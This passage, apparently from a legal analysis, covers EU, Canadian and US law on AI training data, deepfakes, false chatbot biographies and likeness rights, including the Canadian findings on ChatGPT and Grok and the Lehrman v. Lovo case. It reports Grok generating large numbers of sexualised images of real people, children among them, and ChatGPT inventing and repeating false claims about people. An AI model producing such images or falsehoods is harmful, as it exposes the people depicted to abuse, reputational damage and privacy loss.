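The EU has since added a rule that applies to outputs directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

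The person must have given explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation". A general permission to train a model on her photographs could not meet this condition, however broad its wording. A company whose system is meant to make such images must distribute it in a way that lets it reliably collect and prove the consent of the people depicted.

Most image tools have other purposes, and for them the rule depends on safeguards. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the rule if the prohibited images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical changes, and the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them and correct misuse. The recitals mention cleaned training data, refusals, filters and ways for people to report abuse, and allow for different measures when a model's weights are public.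 A provider can therefore comply even if an occasional prohibited image gets through.

The ban covers realistic pictures, video and audio. It does not cover cartoons, pictures in which no one can be identified, or partly nude depictions that do not reveal intimate parts. It also does not cover a realistic edit that humiliates a woman without exposing her body or showing a sexual act.

The prohibition also leaves out many of the people who make these pictures. The ban on using a system applies only to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer, reproduced in *Prohibited AI Practices*, excludes anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. It therefore doesn't cover a man who makes a nude image from a neighbour's photograph at home, though criminal law may apply to him. The company that supplied the tool is still subject to the prohibition. The Act also applies to foreign providers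 when people use their systems' output in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The Commission is still working out how to apply the ban, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticises the prohibition as rushed and objects that companies can still export systems the EU has banned. The regulation leaves existing national remedies in place, including those that protect people's images and privacy.

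The AI Act separately requires disclosure of deepfakes, which it defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to tell people when they are exposed to a deepfake, and providers have had to add marks that software can detect, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Jarovsky notes that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. For evidently artistic or satirical works, the deployer may disclose in a way that does not spoil the work.

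Disclosure protects viewers from being deceived, but it gives the person depicted no power to refuse, so a properly labelled advertisement may still use her face without permission. The definition of a deployer also exempts private users from labelling what they post.

### The edited photograph and the false biography

In Case 2, the stranger's edit is personal data about the woman because people can recognise her. The company running the image tool is very likely a controller, at least if the tool is a consumer service. It may have a legitimate interest in offering photo editing as a service, but that is a poor justification for a degrading picture of someone who never agreed to it. If the edit is sexual, the picture is probably sensitive data, and the company would need her explicit consent or another narrow exception. The AI Act also applies to the provider if the safeguards were inadequate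 and the edit is realistic and exposes intimate parts or shows sexual activity.

The stranger may fall within the household exemption while the picture stays on his computer. He loses the exemption if he posts the picture publicly, and the site that publishes it may then have duties like those in *Russmedia*. The woman can ask the tool's operator and the site for access and erasure, and object to further edits, but this would not remove the stranger's own copy. Her claims would be the same if the developer had never scraped her photographs, or had scraped them with her permission, because she would have agreed only to training.

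The chatbot's false biography in Case 3 is personal data about the man, and the company running the chatbot is responsible for it even though a user asked the question. The invented offence adds to the company's legal problem, because the GDPR generally lets private companies process data about criminal convictions and offences only where the law authorises it. If a false claim about someone's sex life is sensitive data, a false claim that someone was convicted should by the same reasoning fall under this rule.

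If a model generates a false statement about someone, that person can demand that the company stop producing it, delete stored copies and take reasonable steps to keep its outputs about them accurate. They may have to accept a block on their name if the company has no better way to prevent the error. Their consent to training would not excuse the error, because the GDPR's accuracy principle applies whichever legal basis the company uses.

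## Canada: PIPEDA applied to training and to outputs

The GDPR often lets a company train a model without consent if its legitimate interests prevail. Canada's PIPEDA has no general legitimate-interests ground. When Canadian regulators investigated ChatGPT and Grok in 2026, they had to decide whether people had consented to what the companies did with their information, both in training and in outputs.

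### Consent and appropriate purposes

PIPEDA's consent rule applies separately to collecting, using and disclosing personal information, so consent to one does not cover the others. In *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial counterparts describe consent as a core requirement, limited only by exceptions in the legislation. Consent is valid only if the organisation can reasonably expect the person to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what she is agreeing to. She can later withdraw it, subject to reasonable notice and any legal or contractual limits.

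Consent can be express or implied. Someone who gives a shop her address for a delivery implicitly agrees that the driver may see it. Organisations must generally get express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the practice, or if the practice leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm.

Separately, PIPEDA requires that an organisation handle personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would find appropriate in the situation. Regulators consider how sensitive the information is, whether the business has a legitimate need, whether the practice meets that need, whether a less intrusive method would work as well at a similar cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits.

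Under PIPEDA, a company needs both consent and a purpose that a reasonable person would find appropriate. The factors for judging the purpose resemble the GDPR's balancing test, but under the GDPR a favourable balance can replace consent.

British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own privacy laws for businesses, and their regulators can issue binding orders. The federal commissioner can only make recommendations.

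### Why a public web page is not "publicly available"

Organisations may use some publicly available information without consent, but the term covers only information from the kinds of source that the regulations specify, not everything that anyone can read online. British Columbia's regulations list directories, registries and publications but not social media or search engines. Information from social media profiles also falls outside PIPEDA's exception. In Alberta, it must be reasonable to assume that the person provided the information herself, which rules out much of what other people post about her.

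OpenAI did not rely on this exception for its scraping, though it suggested that the exception might cover some licensed material, such as newspaper articles. The exception's limits are still in dispute. Clearview AI, the face recognition company, has challenged provincial regulators in court, and in 2025 an Alberta judge struck the examples of magazines, books and newspapers from that province's definition. Appeals were pending when the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners reported, but they expected a significant part of OpenAI's data to remain outside the exception whatever the courts decided.

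### The investigation of ChatGPT's training

The federal commissioner began investigating OpenAI in April 2023, after someone complained that the company had used their information without consent. A joint investigation with Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta replaced it the following month, and the four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, interviewed employees and tested ChatGPT, but OpenAI refused to let them inspect its systems.

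The regulators accepted that developing a chatbot is an appropriate purpose, but found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information for it. Its training data contained trillions of words. The company had removed some categories of website, such as pornographic sites and, for GPT-4, sites that compile personal details, but kept social media and sites aimed at children. The regulators concluded that the data must have included medical information, political and religious opinions, and claims people made about others.

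OpenAI replied that no less intrusive method could produce a highly capable model. The regulators pointed out that the company had since built a tool to mask personal details, which in their view showed that a less intrusive method would have been available. That inference is weak, because a tool that exists in 2025 may not have been feasible at a similar cost in 2021. Their complaint about social media and children's sites is stronger, since OpenAI was already excluding other categories of website.

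OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented to the training. It said that it had no practical way to notify people it could not identify in the raw data, and that anyone who posts without access restrictions expects less privacy. It cited an Alberta judge's view that people who post without using privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts.

The regulators rejected the comparison to a search engine, which leads users to a page, while ChatGPT generates new text, some of it false. Few people had heard of such a service when OpenAI trained these models. Some of the posts were decades old, and people other than their subjects had written many of them. Anyone who looked up OpenAI's privacy policy after the launch would have learned about the training only after the company had taken their data. Because much of the information was sensitive and the use was unexpected, implied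 consent was not enough.

The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators reached a different result on people's conversations with ChatGPT. They found it appropriate for OpenAI to use some of these to improve the model, because it had separated the conversations from user accounts and filtered out some personal details. But they held that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, since people might reveal sensitive facts and many did not know that human trainers might read their conversations.

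### ChatGPT's answers as a separate disclosure

When ChatGPT includes personal information in an answer, OpenAI discloses that information, and PIPEDA requires consent for the disclosure. OpenAI objected that the law does not apply to answers people use for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators replied that this exemption protects individuals, not an organisation running a commercial service.

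OpenAI also argued that its models seldom disclosed private information. It had trained them to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, and reported that GPT-3.5 blocked 98 per cent of such information and GPT-4 blocked all of it. It added that most private individuals appear too rarely in the training data to come up in an answer, which fits what researchers have found about how models learn names and faces. The percentages are less reassuring because OpenAI did not corroborate them and defined private information more narrowly than the law does. For example, it had no measure of how often the models repeated opinions or rumours about people.

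The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent to disclose information that was sensitive or that people would not expect ChatGPT to reveal. People would not expect disclosures about anyone who is not a public figure, and may not expect some disclosures about public figures. In the regulators' tests, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5, which had no search function. Removing someone from the training data would not prevent ChatGPT from disclosing information it finds by searching the web.

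The consent findings concern information that OpenAI had collected. The regulators dealt with invented statements mainly under PIPEDA's accuracy principle, which requires personal information to be as accurate as its purpose demands, so a wedding speech can contain more errors than a report on a job applicant. In OpenAI's general tests, between 20 and 50 per cent of answers were wrong, depending on the model and subject, but OpenAI had not designed those tests to assess answers about people. During testing, ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when the investigators questioned it.

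### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and told the regulators that it had not built its current models on either. It also developed a tool that masks names, telephone numbers and other identifying details of private individuals before training. For instance, a forum post about an illness can remain in the data without the name of the person who has it. For public figures, the tool is meant to keep names but mask private details such as home addresses.

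OpenAI tested the tool on a public collection of about 300,000 artificial text samples. After training on a small part of it, the tool found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal information, with a false positive rate of 3 to 6 per cent. This is a good result, but the tool was trained and tested on similar artificial text, and web pages are messier. Even a 1 per cent miss rate would leave a great deal of personal information in a dataset of trillions of words. OpenAI also keeps the unfiltered data.

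OpenAI uses a blocklist for outputs. Someone who wants a false statement corrected or her information removed can ask the company to stop ChatGPT from mentioning her. If OpenAI can verify that the information is hers, it adds details such as her name to the list, and filters check both requests and answers for them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners noted that OpenAI will do this only if it can link the information uniquely to the person asking, which is often impossible, so people with common names may get no help.

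OpenAI has since found a way to block a single detail about a public figure, so that ChatGPT can withhold a false statement and still discuss the rest. The company can also prompt ChatGPT to search the web for current information about someone who has asked for a correction. It told the regulators that it could not remove one person's information from a finished model, so it filters that information out of later training runs.

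### Why the regulators disagreed about consent

All four regulators found that OpenAI had broken the law, but they disagreed about whether its changes were enough.

The federal commissioner declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved". He accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent when it trains future models on public web pages, as long as it meaningfully reduces the risks to privacy. He reasoned that masking and other measures would keep out most private information, that OpenAI had promised to explain its practices more clearly, and that more people now know how companies train AI. He cited a Supreme Court of Canada judgment that statutes can adapt to new technology.

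The commissioner acknowledged that some information in future datasets would still be years old, or would have been posted by others without the subject's knowledge. This makes it hard to call the result consent. If a woman's cousin mentioned her on a forum in 2012, the public's later familiarity with chatbots doesn't mean she agreed to anything. The commissioner was openly balancing privacy against free expression and commercial needs, much as a European regulator would under legitimate interests. The decision is more persuasive as a judgement that the remaining risk is tolerable than as a finding that people consented.

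The British Columbia and Alberta regulators could not take the same approach because their laws define implied consent more strictly. In British Columbia, a person implicitly consents if she voluntarily gives her information to an organisation for a purpose that would be obvious to a reasonable person at the time. Otherwise, the organisation must notify her and give her a reasonable chance to refuse. Alberta's rules are similar. Someone who posts on a forum has not given her information to OpenAI for training, and OpenAI never notified her. The two regulators concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the data it scraped and could not do so. They left the complaint unresolved but joined the recommendations. They declined to rule on models they had not examined.

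They applied the same rules to ChatGPT's answers and again found no valid consent. Disclosure needs its own consent, which was missing for the same reason, so the finding does not mean that unlawful training automatically makes every later output unlawful.

Quebec's regulator also left consent unresolved, because OpenAI could not document how it had informed people or obtained consent where the law required it. It separately found that ChatGPT should have excluded users' conversations from training by default, because Quebec's law requires privacy settings to start at their most protective level.

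### How Grok came to edit strangers' photographs

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's second finding, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), is about the social network X and X.AI, the developer of Grok. The European inquiries cover the same episode.

Grok could generate images from August 2024, at first with another company's model and from December with xAI's own. From March 2025, X users could ask the public @Grok account to generate images, and about a month later to edit them. After a July upgrade, edited pictures preserved the original person's face more faithfully. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced a button that opened pictures on X, including other users' pictures, in Grok's editor.

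Users were soon producing large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok generated about three million between 29 December and 8 January. Press reports put the total at 1.8 million. The commissioner did not endorse any estimate, but the companies did not deny that the images existed. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts in response to reports from Canadian users, a figure that cannot be compared with the worldwide estimates.

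The companies began investigating on 28 December. On 8 January, xAI blocked the @Grok account from making sexualised pictures of identifiable people, and on 14 January it extended the block to the other versions of Grok. The commissioner opened his investigation the next day and later criticised the companies for taking more than ten days to introduce these measures.

### Consent to a false image

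The commissioner first found that a deepfake is personal information under PIPEDA, which defines the term as information about an identifiable individual. He reasoned that a deepfake appears to be about a specific person, even though what it shows is untrue. The EU's Court of Justice similarly treats a false claim about a person as that person's personal data.

X and xAI needed express consent to generate sexualised images of people for three reasons. Such images are sensitive. People do not expect a stranger to sexualise an ordinary picture of them, such as a holiday photograph, and they may not have posted the picture themselves. The images can also cause serious harm, including sexual extortion and the loss of a job. The companies had no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted.

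The companies argued that they did not need consent because "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate" and were making the pictures for personal or artistic purposes. The commissioner disagreed because the companies collect the requests and photographs, as they acknowledge in their own privacy policies. They also built the tool, host it and offer it as part of a business. PIPEDA's consent requirements therefore applied to them, whatever responsibility the users also bore.

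xAI's choice of training data plays no part in this reasoning. The commissioner considered the pictures and requests that users supplied, the images Grok made from them and the safeguards around the service. Had xAI obtained signed consent from everyone in its training data, it would still have needed express consent for the sexualised images.

### When a company cannot practically ask

X and xAI said they never intended Grok to make such images. The commissioner accepted that offering an image generator and editor is a legitimate business, but found that this did not justify a tool that let people make sexualised deepfakes without consent. He thought the companies could have prevented much of the harm, at a similar cost, by building strong safeguards before launch.

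X had assessed the risks of Grok's earlier image model but did not add the new model to its assessment until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk and had not considered that large numbers of users might try to make them. It also did not separately assess the @Grok account, although that account posts its pictures in public threads.

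The commissioner recognised that checking the consent of everyone depicted might be impractical for a general social network or a free chatbot. But a company cannot use this difficulty as an excuse if its own design choices created it. In 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal took a similar view of Facebook's argument that compliance was practically impossible. The Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal in March 2026 and had not ruled when the OpenAI report appeared.

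If a company cannot verify a person's consent, it must have effective safeguards that stop the tool from making pictures that require that consent. The safeguards do not replace consent.

The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image feature until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with his conclusions and refused, arguing that they were taking all reasonable steps, but agreed to annual independent audits, regular monitoring and quarterly reports. They had already improved their detection of requests to remove clothing and stopped non-paying users from generating images in one part of the Grok app. X reported that violations had fallen by about half, but it was unclear what total this referred to. The commissioner declared the complaint well-founded and unresolved.

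The Privacy Commissioner could not order a suspension. His investigation was also limited to sexualised images, so he made no finding on realistic pictures that humiliate someone in another way, or on advertisements that use a person's face.

### Training, outputs and the source of the likeness

In both findings, the regulators held the company responsible for what its service generated, even though a user made the request. They accepted the general purpose of each service but objected to how the company had pursued it. They also applied the same test for express consent to a written answer and to an edited photograph.

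Training data mattered to the federal commissioner's decision about ChatGPT's answers because those answers drew on it. Masking private people's names before training makes the model less likely to reveal information about them. Masking would have done little for the people in the Grok pictures, because users supplied their photographs or selected them on X. The two decisions differ because people's information reached the outputs in different ways.

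The commissioner also accepted OpenAI's evidence more readily than X's. He relied on OpenAI's own tests of its masking tool, without access to its systems, but would not accept X's unexplained figure. OpenAI had supplied measurements, and the harm from the Grok images was more serious and had already happened. Even so, his conditional approval of ChatGPT depends on promises and tests that nobody outside OpenAI had fully checked.

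### Bill C-36

The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026, four days after the Grok finding. The bill would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. According to *Bill C-36* (2026), by the law firm Fasken, this is the third reform attempt in six years, and the new law would still be based on consent.

It would, however, add an exception for legitimate interests. Miller Thomson, another law firm, explains that an organisation could use someone's information without consent only if a reasonable person would expect it to and the aim was not to influence that individual's behaviour or decisions. The organisation would also have to assess the privacy risks beforehand, reduce them, document its reasoning and describe the activity in its privacy policy. This would be a more honest basis for what the federal commissioner allowed OpenAI to do, because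 nobody would have to pretend that people had agreed. Sexualised edits made by strangers would still fail the test, because a reasonable person would not expect them.

Enforcement would change more. The Privacy Commissioner currently cannot issue binding orders or impose fines directly, according to MLT Aikins' *Implications of Canada's proposed privacy overhaul Bill C-36 for organizations*. Under the bill, a new commissioner would take over private-sector privacy from the present office, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. Stan's *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose fines of up to C$25 million. The bill would also let people request the deletion of their data and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to CP24's *Ottawa introduces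 privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026).

Bill C-36 was still before Parliament when members returned in September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, so its protections do not yet apply. Law professor Michael Geist, cited in Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), does not expect it to take effect until about 2030. A separate bill, C-34, would impose safety duties on social media platforms and chatbot services, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, and might deal more directly with services like Grok.

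### The actor, the holiday photographs and the false biography

In Case 1, the actor's release is express consent to collect her recordings and use them to train the model. The advertisement is a further use of her information, and publishing it is a disclosure. Both the company and its customer probably need her express consent for these, because she had no reason to expect that a business she had never met would show her recommending its product. That is probably so even if a performer's face and voice are not sensitive, as the company might argue in claiming that implied consent is enough. The answer is clearer in British Columbia, because advertising was not an obvious purpose when she handed over the recordings. Using an actor in an advertisement is an ordinary commercial purpose, so a properly worded agreement would solve the problem.

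In Case 2, the woman's photographs are publicly accessible but not "publicly available" under PIPEDA, so the developer needs consent to scrape them. The federal commissioner's approval of implied consent is unlikely to help an image developer much. It depended on a tool that removes identifying details from text, and a photograph still shows a face after the name is removed. A developer could blur faces before training, but its model would then be worse at drawing people.

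The stranger who requests the degrading edit may fall within PIPEDA's exemption for purely personal purposes, but the company running the tool does not. If the edit is sexualised, the Grok finding applies almost exactly, and the company needs either the woman's express consent or safeguards that prevent the edit. The finding does not cover other degrading edits, but by the same reasoning they should still require express consent, because she would not expect them and they could seriously harm her. Her agreement to training would make no difference in either case.

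The man in Case 3 has a claim even though the biography is false, because it is still information about an identifiable person. The accuracy principle is more useful to him than consent, since it would be odd to ask whether he consented to the disclosure of an offence he never committed. A warning that chatbots make mistakes would not necessarily protect the company, because the regulators found OpenAI's warnings insufficient. OpenAI has since reported that, in a test of biographies, a version of GPT-5 made errors in 3.7 per cent of cases without web search and 1 per cent with it. The test covered notable people, so it is weak evidence of how accurately the model would describe him.

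Masking his name in training data would not reliably prevent the error, because no document there connects him with the offence. The model could still make that false connection when a user types his name. The blocklist is more likely to help if he can prove which information is about him. He may not be able to if he shares his name with many others, and under current federal law the commissioner could only recommend that the company do more.

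## The right of publicity and digital replica laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR or PIPEDA, so an American who objects to an AI picture of herself usually has to rely on state laws about identity, mainly the right of publicity. A claim depends on how someone used her name, face or voice, and seldom on how they obtained it.

### From privacy to property

In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued that American courts should protect a right "to be let alone". *Data as Likeness* (Takhshid, 2024) traces what followed. In *Roberson* (1902), New York's highest court rejected the claim of a woman whose portrait appeared on some 25,000 prints advertising flour without her knowledge. The decision was unpopular, and the state legislature responded with a statute that is still in force. In 1905 Georgia's supreme court recognised the right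 without a statute, in a case where an insurance company had used an artist's photograph in a newspaper advertisement.

The property side came later, in a 1953 dispute between two chewing-gum companies over pictures of baseball players. A federal appeals court held that a player could sell the exclusive right to use his picture, which it called a right of publicity. The law scholar William Prosser, meanwhile, classed taking someone's name or likeness as one of four privacy wrongs.

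American courts and legislatures have never fully settled whether the right of publicity protects a person's dignity or is a form of property. If it protects dignity, private people with no commercial fame can use it just as film stars can, while if it is property, an actor can license it and, in many states, her heirs can inherit it.

### What a claimant has to prove

Each state has its own version of the right of publicity. Under California's common law, a claimant must show that the defendant used her identity without consent, gained an advantage from it, and injured her by doing so. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) sets out the four elements of a claim under New York's statute. The defendant must have used the claimant's name, portrait, picture or voice, within New York, for advertising or trade, and without her written consent.

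Courts have interpreted identity broadly. Bette Midler won against Ford even though the singer in its advertisement was an imitator. A federal appeals court let the television presenter Vanna White sue Samsung over a robot that resembled her. New York's highest court allowed a mother and daughter to sue over a photograph of them bathing, taken from behind, because a jury might find them identifiable from other features. By the same reasoning, an AI picture can use a woman's identity even if the user never typed her name.

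Training by itself rarely satisfies these elements. A developer that copies a photograph and adjusts a model's weights has not shown the photograph to anyone or used the woman in it to attract customers. She could argue that this is a use for trade because the picture helped build a product the developer sells. But Prosser thought the wrong lay in exploiting a person's name "as a symbol of his identity", and a face among two billion training pictures is used only as an example of a face. The argument is stronger when a company trains a model on one performer to sell her voice, although she can then base her claim on the sale of the voice without relying on the training.

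### News, parody and transformative use

Written consent is a complete defence if it covers the use in question. The other defences protect free expression. New York courts do not apply the statute to newsworthy matters, so a newspaper can print a politician's picture without asking, even though it sells copies. Satire and parody also receive strong protection.

California courts also consider whether the defendant transformed the likeness into something that is mainly the defendant's own expression. In 2001 the state's supreme court ruled that an artist who sold T-shirts with his realistic drawings of the Three Stooges, a comedy act, had not transformed their likenesses. *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011) is a closer parallel to generative AI. The rock band No Doubt had licensed avatars of its members to a video game company for a few songs, but players could unlock the avatars and make them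 perform other artists' music. The band's consent to the avatars did not settle what players could make them do, and a California appeals court let its claim proceed because the avatars were literal copies doing what the band was famous for.

This defence will be hard to use for a realistic AI replica, because the replica is meant to be faithful. It is also easy to confuse with a similar defence in copyright. Another federal judge called the training of Anthropic's Claude models on books "exceedingly transformative", but he was considering how the developer used the books, whereas the court in a publicity case considers how the finished picture uses the person.

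### Lehrman v. Lovo

Lovo, a company that sold computer-generated narration, hired the New York voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelance marketplace Fiverr without revealing its name. In 2019 it paid Sage $400 for what it described as test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside the company would hear. In 2020 it paid Lehrman $1,200 after assuring him that the recordings were for "research purposes only". In 2023 the two heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Lovo was selling clones of both voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

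In July 2025, Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss the case. He took the actors' allegations as true, so he decided which claims the law allows without deciding what Lovo did.

The actors alleged that Lovo infringed copyright by training its model on their recordings. Oetken dismissed this claim because they had not explained what training is or how it works, but he allowed them to amend it and suggested that the fix might be straightforward. He did not decide whether the training was fair use, copyright's exception for certain unlicensed uses. He also found it plausible that Lovo had no licence to train on the recordings. Fiverr's standard terms, which let buyers use a voice recording "for any purpose except" commercials, might well have covered training, but Lovo's messages to the actors had promised a narrower use.

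Oetken rejected the copyright claims over the cloned voices because US copyright law lets anyone imitate the sounds in a recording as long as they don't copy the recording itself. He also dismissed the actors' trademark claims. Their voices were the product clients bought, not a mark identifying who made it, and he feared the actors' theory would let them sue any newcomer who happened to sound like them.

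The claims under New York's publicity statute survived, even though Lovo had given the voice clones invented names. Lovo argued that because the state had passed a separate law on digital replicas of dead performers, it must have left living people unprotected. Oetken disagreed, partly because New York's highest court had accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated image can be a portrait. He thought that cloning made protection more necessary, since a short recording could yield a voice "capable of saying anything, forever".

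Oetken's treatment of the time limit may matter for other AI cases. A claimant has one year from first publication to sue, and Lovo had first published the voices more than a year before the suit. But republication restarts the period, and he found it plausible that a system that continually produces new recordings keeps republishing the voice.

The actors could also pursue Lovo for breach of contract, and Sage could pursue it for using her original recording in a presentation to investors. The contract claim connects the training to the voice clones, because Lovo's promises about how it would use the recordings are relevant to both. The publicity claim, by contrast, would be much the same if Lovo had trained on the recordings with full permission and then sold the cloned voices without it.

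The court has not issued a final judgment. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, and Oetken paused the case on 28 May 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on another request to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo listed about $245,000 in assets, so even if the actors win, there may be little to collect, particularly for the thousands of other voices that Lovo advertised.

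### State laws on replicas and the tools that make them

Some legislatures have begun to address AI imitation explicitly. TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* reports that protection depends on where a person lives, and quotes a lawyer who considers California's laws the most developed.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voice to the state's existing protection of names and pictures, and covers simulations as well as recordings. It also makes it unlawful to supply a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation, so liability can also arise from supplying a model. A model fine-tuned to generate one singer is a clear example, but a general-purpose image model is not, because depicting singers is not its primary purpose, even though it can depict thousands of them.

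California has long let people sue over the use of their name, voice or picture in products and advertising. Since January 2025 it has also restricted digital replicas of dead performers in films and sound recordings without their estates' consent. New York's equivalent law covers computer-made performances so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe the performer gave them. New York separately lets living people sue over sexually explicit fakes of themselves.

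### The Take It Down Act

The federal Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Under the Act, consent to the creation of an intimate image does not establish consent to its publication, so consent to training, an even earlier step, could hardly establish it.

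The Act is also narrow. It does not cover fake advertisements, cloned voices or humiliating pictures of people who are fully dressed. The offence concerns publication, so someone who makes a sexual picture and does not share it has not committed it.

### The NO FAKES bill

Congress has been considering a broader federal law for several years. The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of her voice or likeness. The bill would cover only replicas that are new, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person, and that show her in a performance or appearance that never happened or was fundamentally altered.

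The bill would create liability for making an unauthorised replica available to the public. It would also create liability for supplying a product or service that is primarily designed to replicate a "specifically identified individual" without authorisation, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed for that use. Suppliers of other tools, including most general image generators, would not be liable merely because users make replicas with them. A company that posts the pictures itself, as the @Grok account did on X, would probably not be protected, because the protection covers only supplying the tool.

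Under the bill, a website that hosts users' uploads would be liable only after it had received a proper notice or court order, or had deliberately avoided receiving one. Most others would be liable only if they actually knew that the replica was unauthorised, or had deliberately avoided finding out. The bill also exempts replicas in news reports, documentaries, criticism, satire and parody, unless the replicas are sexually explicit.

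Its rules on licences address the actor's problem in Case 1 more directly. A living person's licence would be valid only if it were in writing, signed by her or her representative, reasonably specific about the intended uses, and limited to ten years. A child's licence could last no more than five years and would need a court's approval. A person could not sell the right outright during her lifetime. A case that Oetken mentions shows why this is a sensible precaution. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights to a society, which successfully sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her business.

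The bill's time limit on licences is weak, because anyone holding an authorised replica could keep using it after the licence expired, in any way the licence had allowed. An advertisement made in the ninth year of a licence could still run in the fifteenth if the contract permitted it. The bill does not require consent to training. The right it creates covers replicas and the tools designed to make them.

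The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill on 18 June 2026, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported. On 30 September Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. In 2024 Senator Cory Booker had blocked Cruz's attempt to pass the Take It Down Act in the same way, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked* recounts. That bill became law the following year, so an objection of this kind need not prevent a bill from eventually passing. But the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and if the bill Cruz blocked has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

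The NO FAKES Act would override future state laws on replicas, according to the sponsors' summary in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. States may therefore have an interest in acting before it passes. One national standard would be easier for companies to follow, but it could also prevent states from regulating something the bill leaves out, such as realistic fakes that people make and never publish.

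### Denmark and Cyprus

Denmark proposed to protect ordinary people's faces and voices through copyright law. In June 2025 its governing coalition and six opposition parties, which together held more than 80 per cent of the seats in parliament, agreed to make it illegal to share deepfakes and other digital imitations of personal characteristics, with exceptions for parody and satire. Irish Legal News' *Denmark responds to deepfake era with copyright protection for faces and voices* reports that performers would also receive extra protection against realistic imitations. The protection would be broader than under most American publicity laws because a claimant would not have to show that the imitation was commercial. Like the NO FAKES bill, the plan covers sharing and does not regulate training.

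The agreement was still a proposal in January 2026, although press reports often described it as law. That month, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) pointed out its main practical limit, which is that the rules would apply only in Denmark. The largest platforms and search engines would block the illegal material there, but people elsewhere could still see it unless their countries passed similar rules.

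Cyprus has adopted copyright provisions on deepfakes. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* finds a paradox in using copyright, which is mainly a property right, for this purpose. The criticism is fair, because copyright rewards people for creating something, and people don't create their own faces. Copyright is attractive in practice because platforms already have procedures for removing infringing material.

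### Contracts that cover both stages

Some of the newer American laws regulate the agreement instead of the picture. Since January 2025, California and New York have refused to enforce certain replica clauses in contracts for personal or professional services. A clause fails if three things are true together:

- It allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
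- It does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity.
- The person had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica terms nor a union contract that covers replicas.

A vague clause can therefore still bind an actor who had a lawyer, on the theory that the lawyer could have objected. The laws also apply only to clauses about replacing someone's work. A clause that lets a company train a general speech model on an actor's recordings is not obviously one of these, even if the model later takes work away from actors in general.

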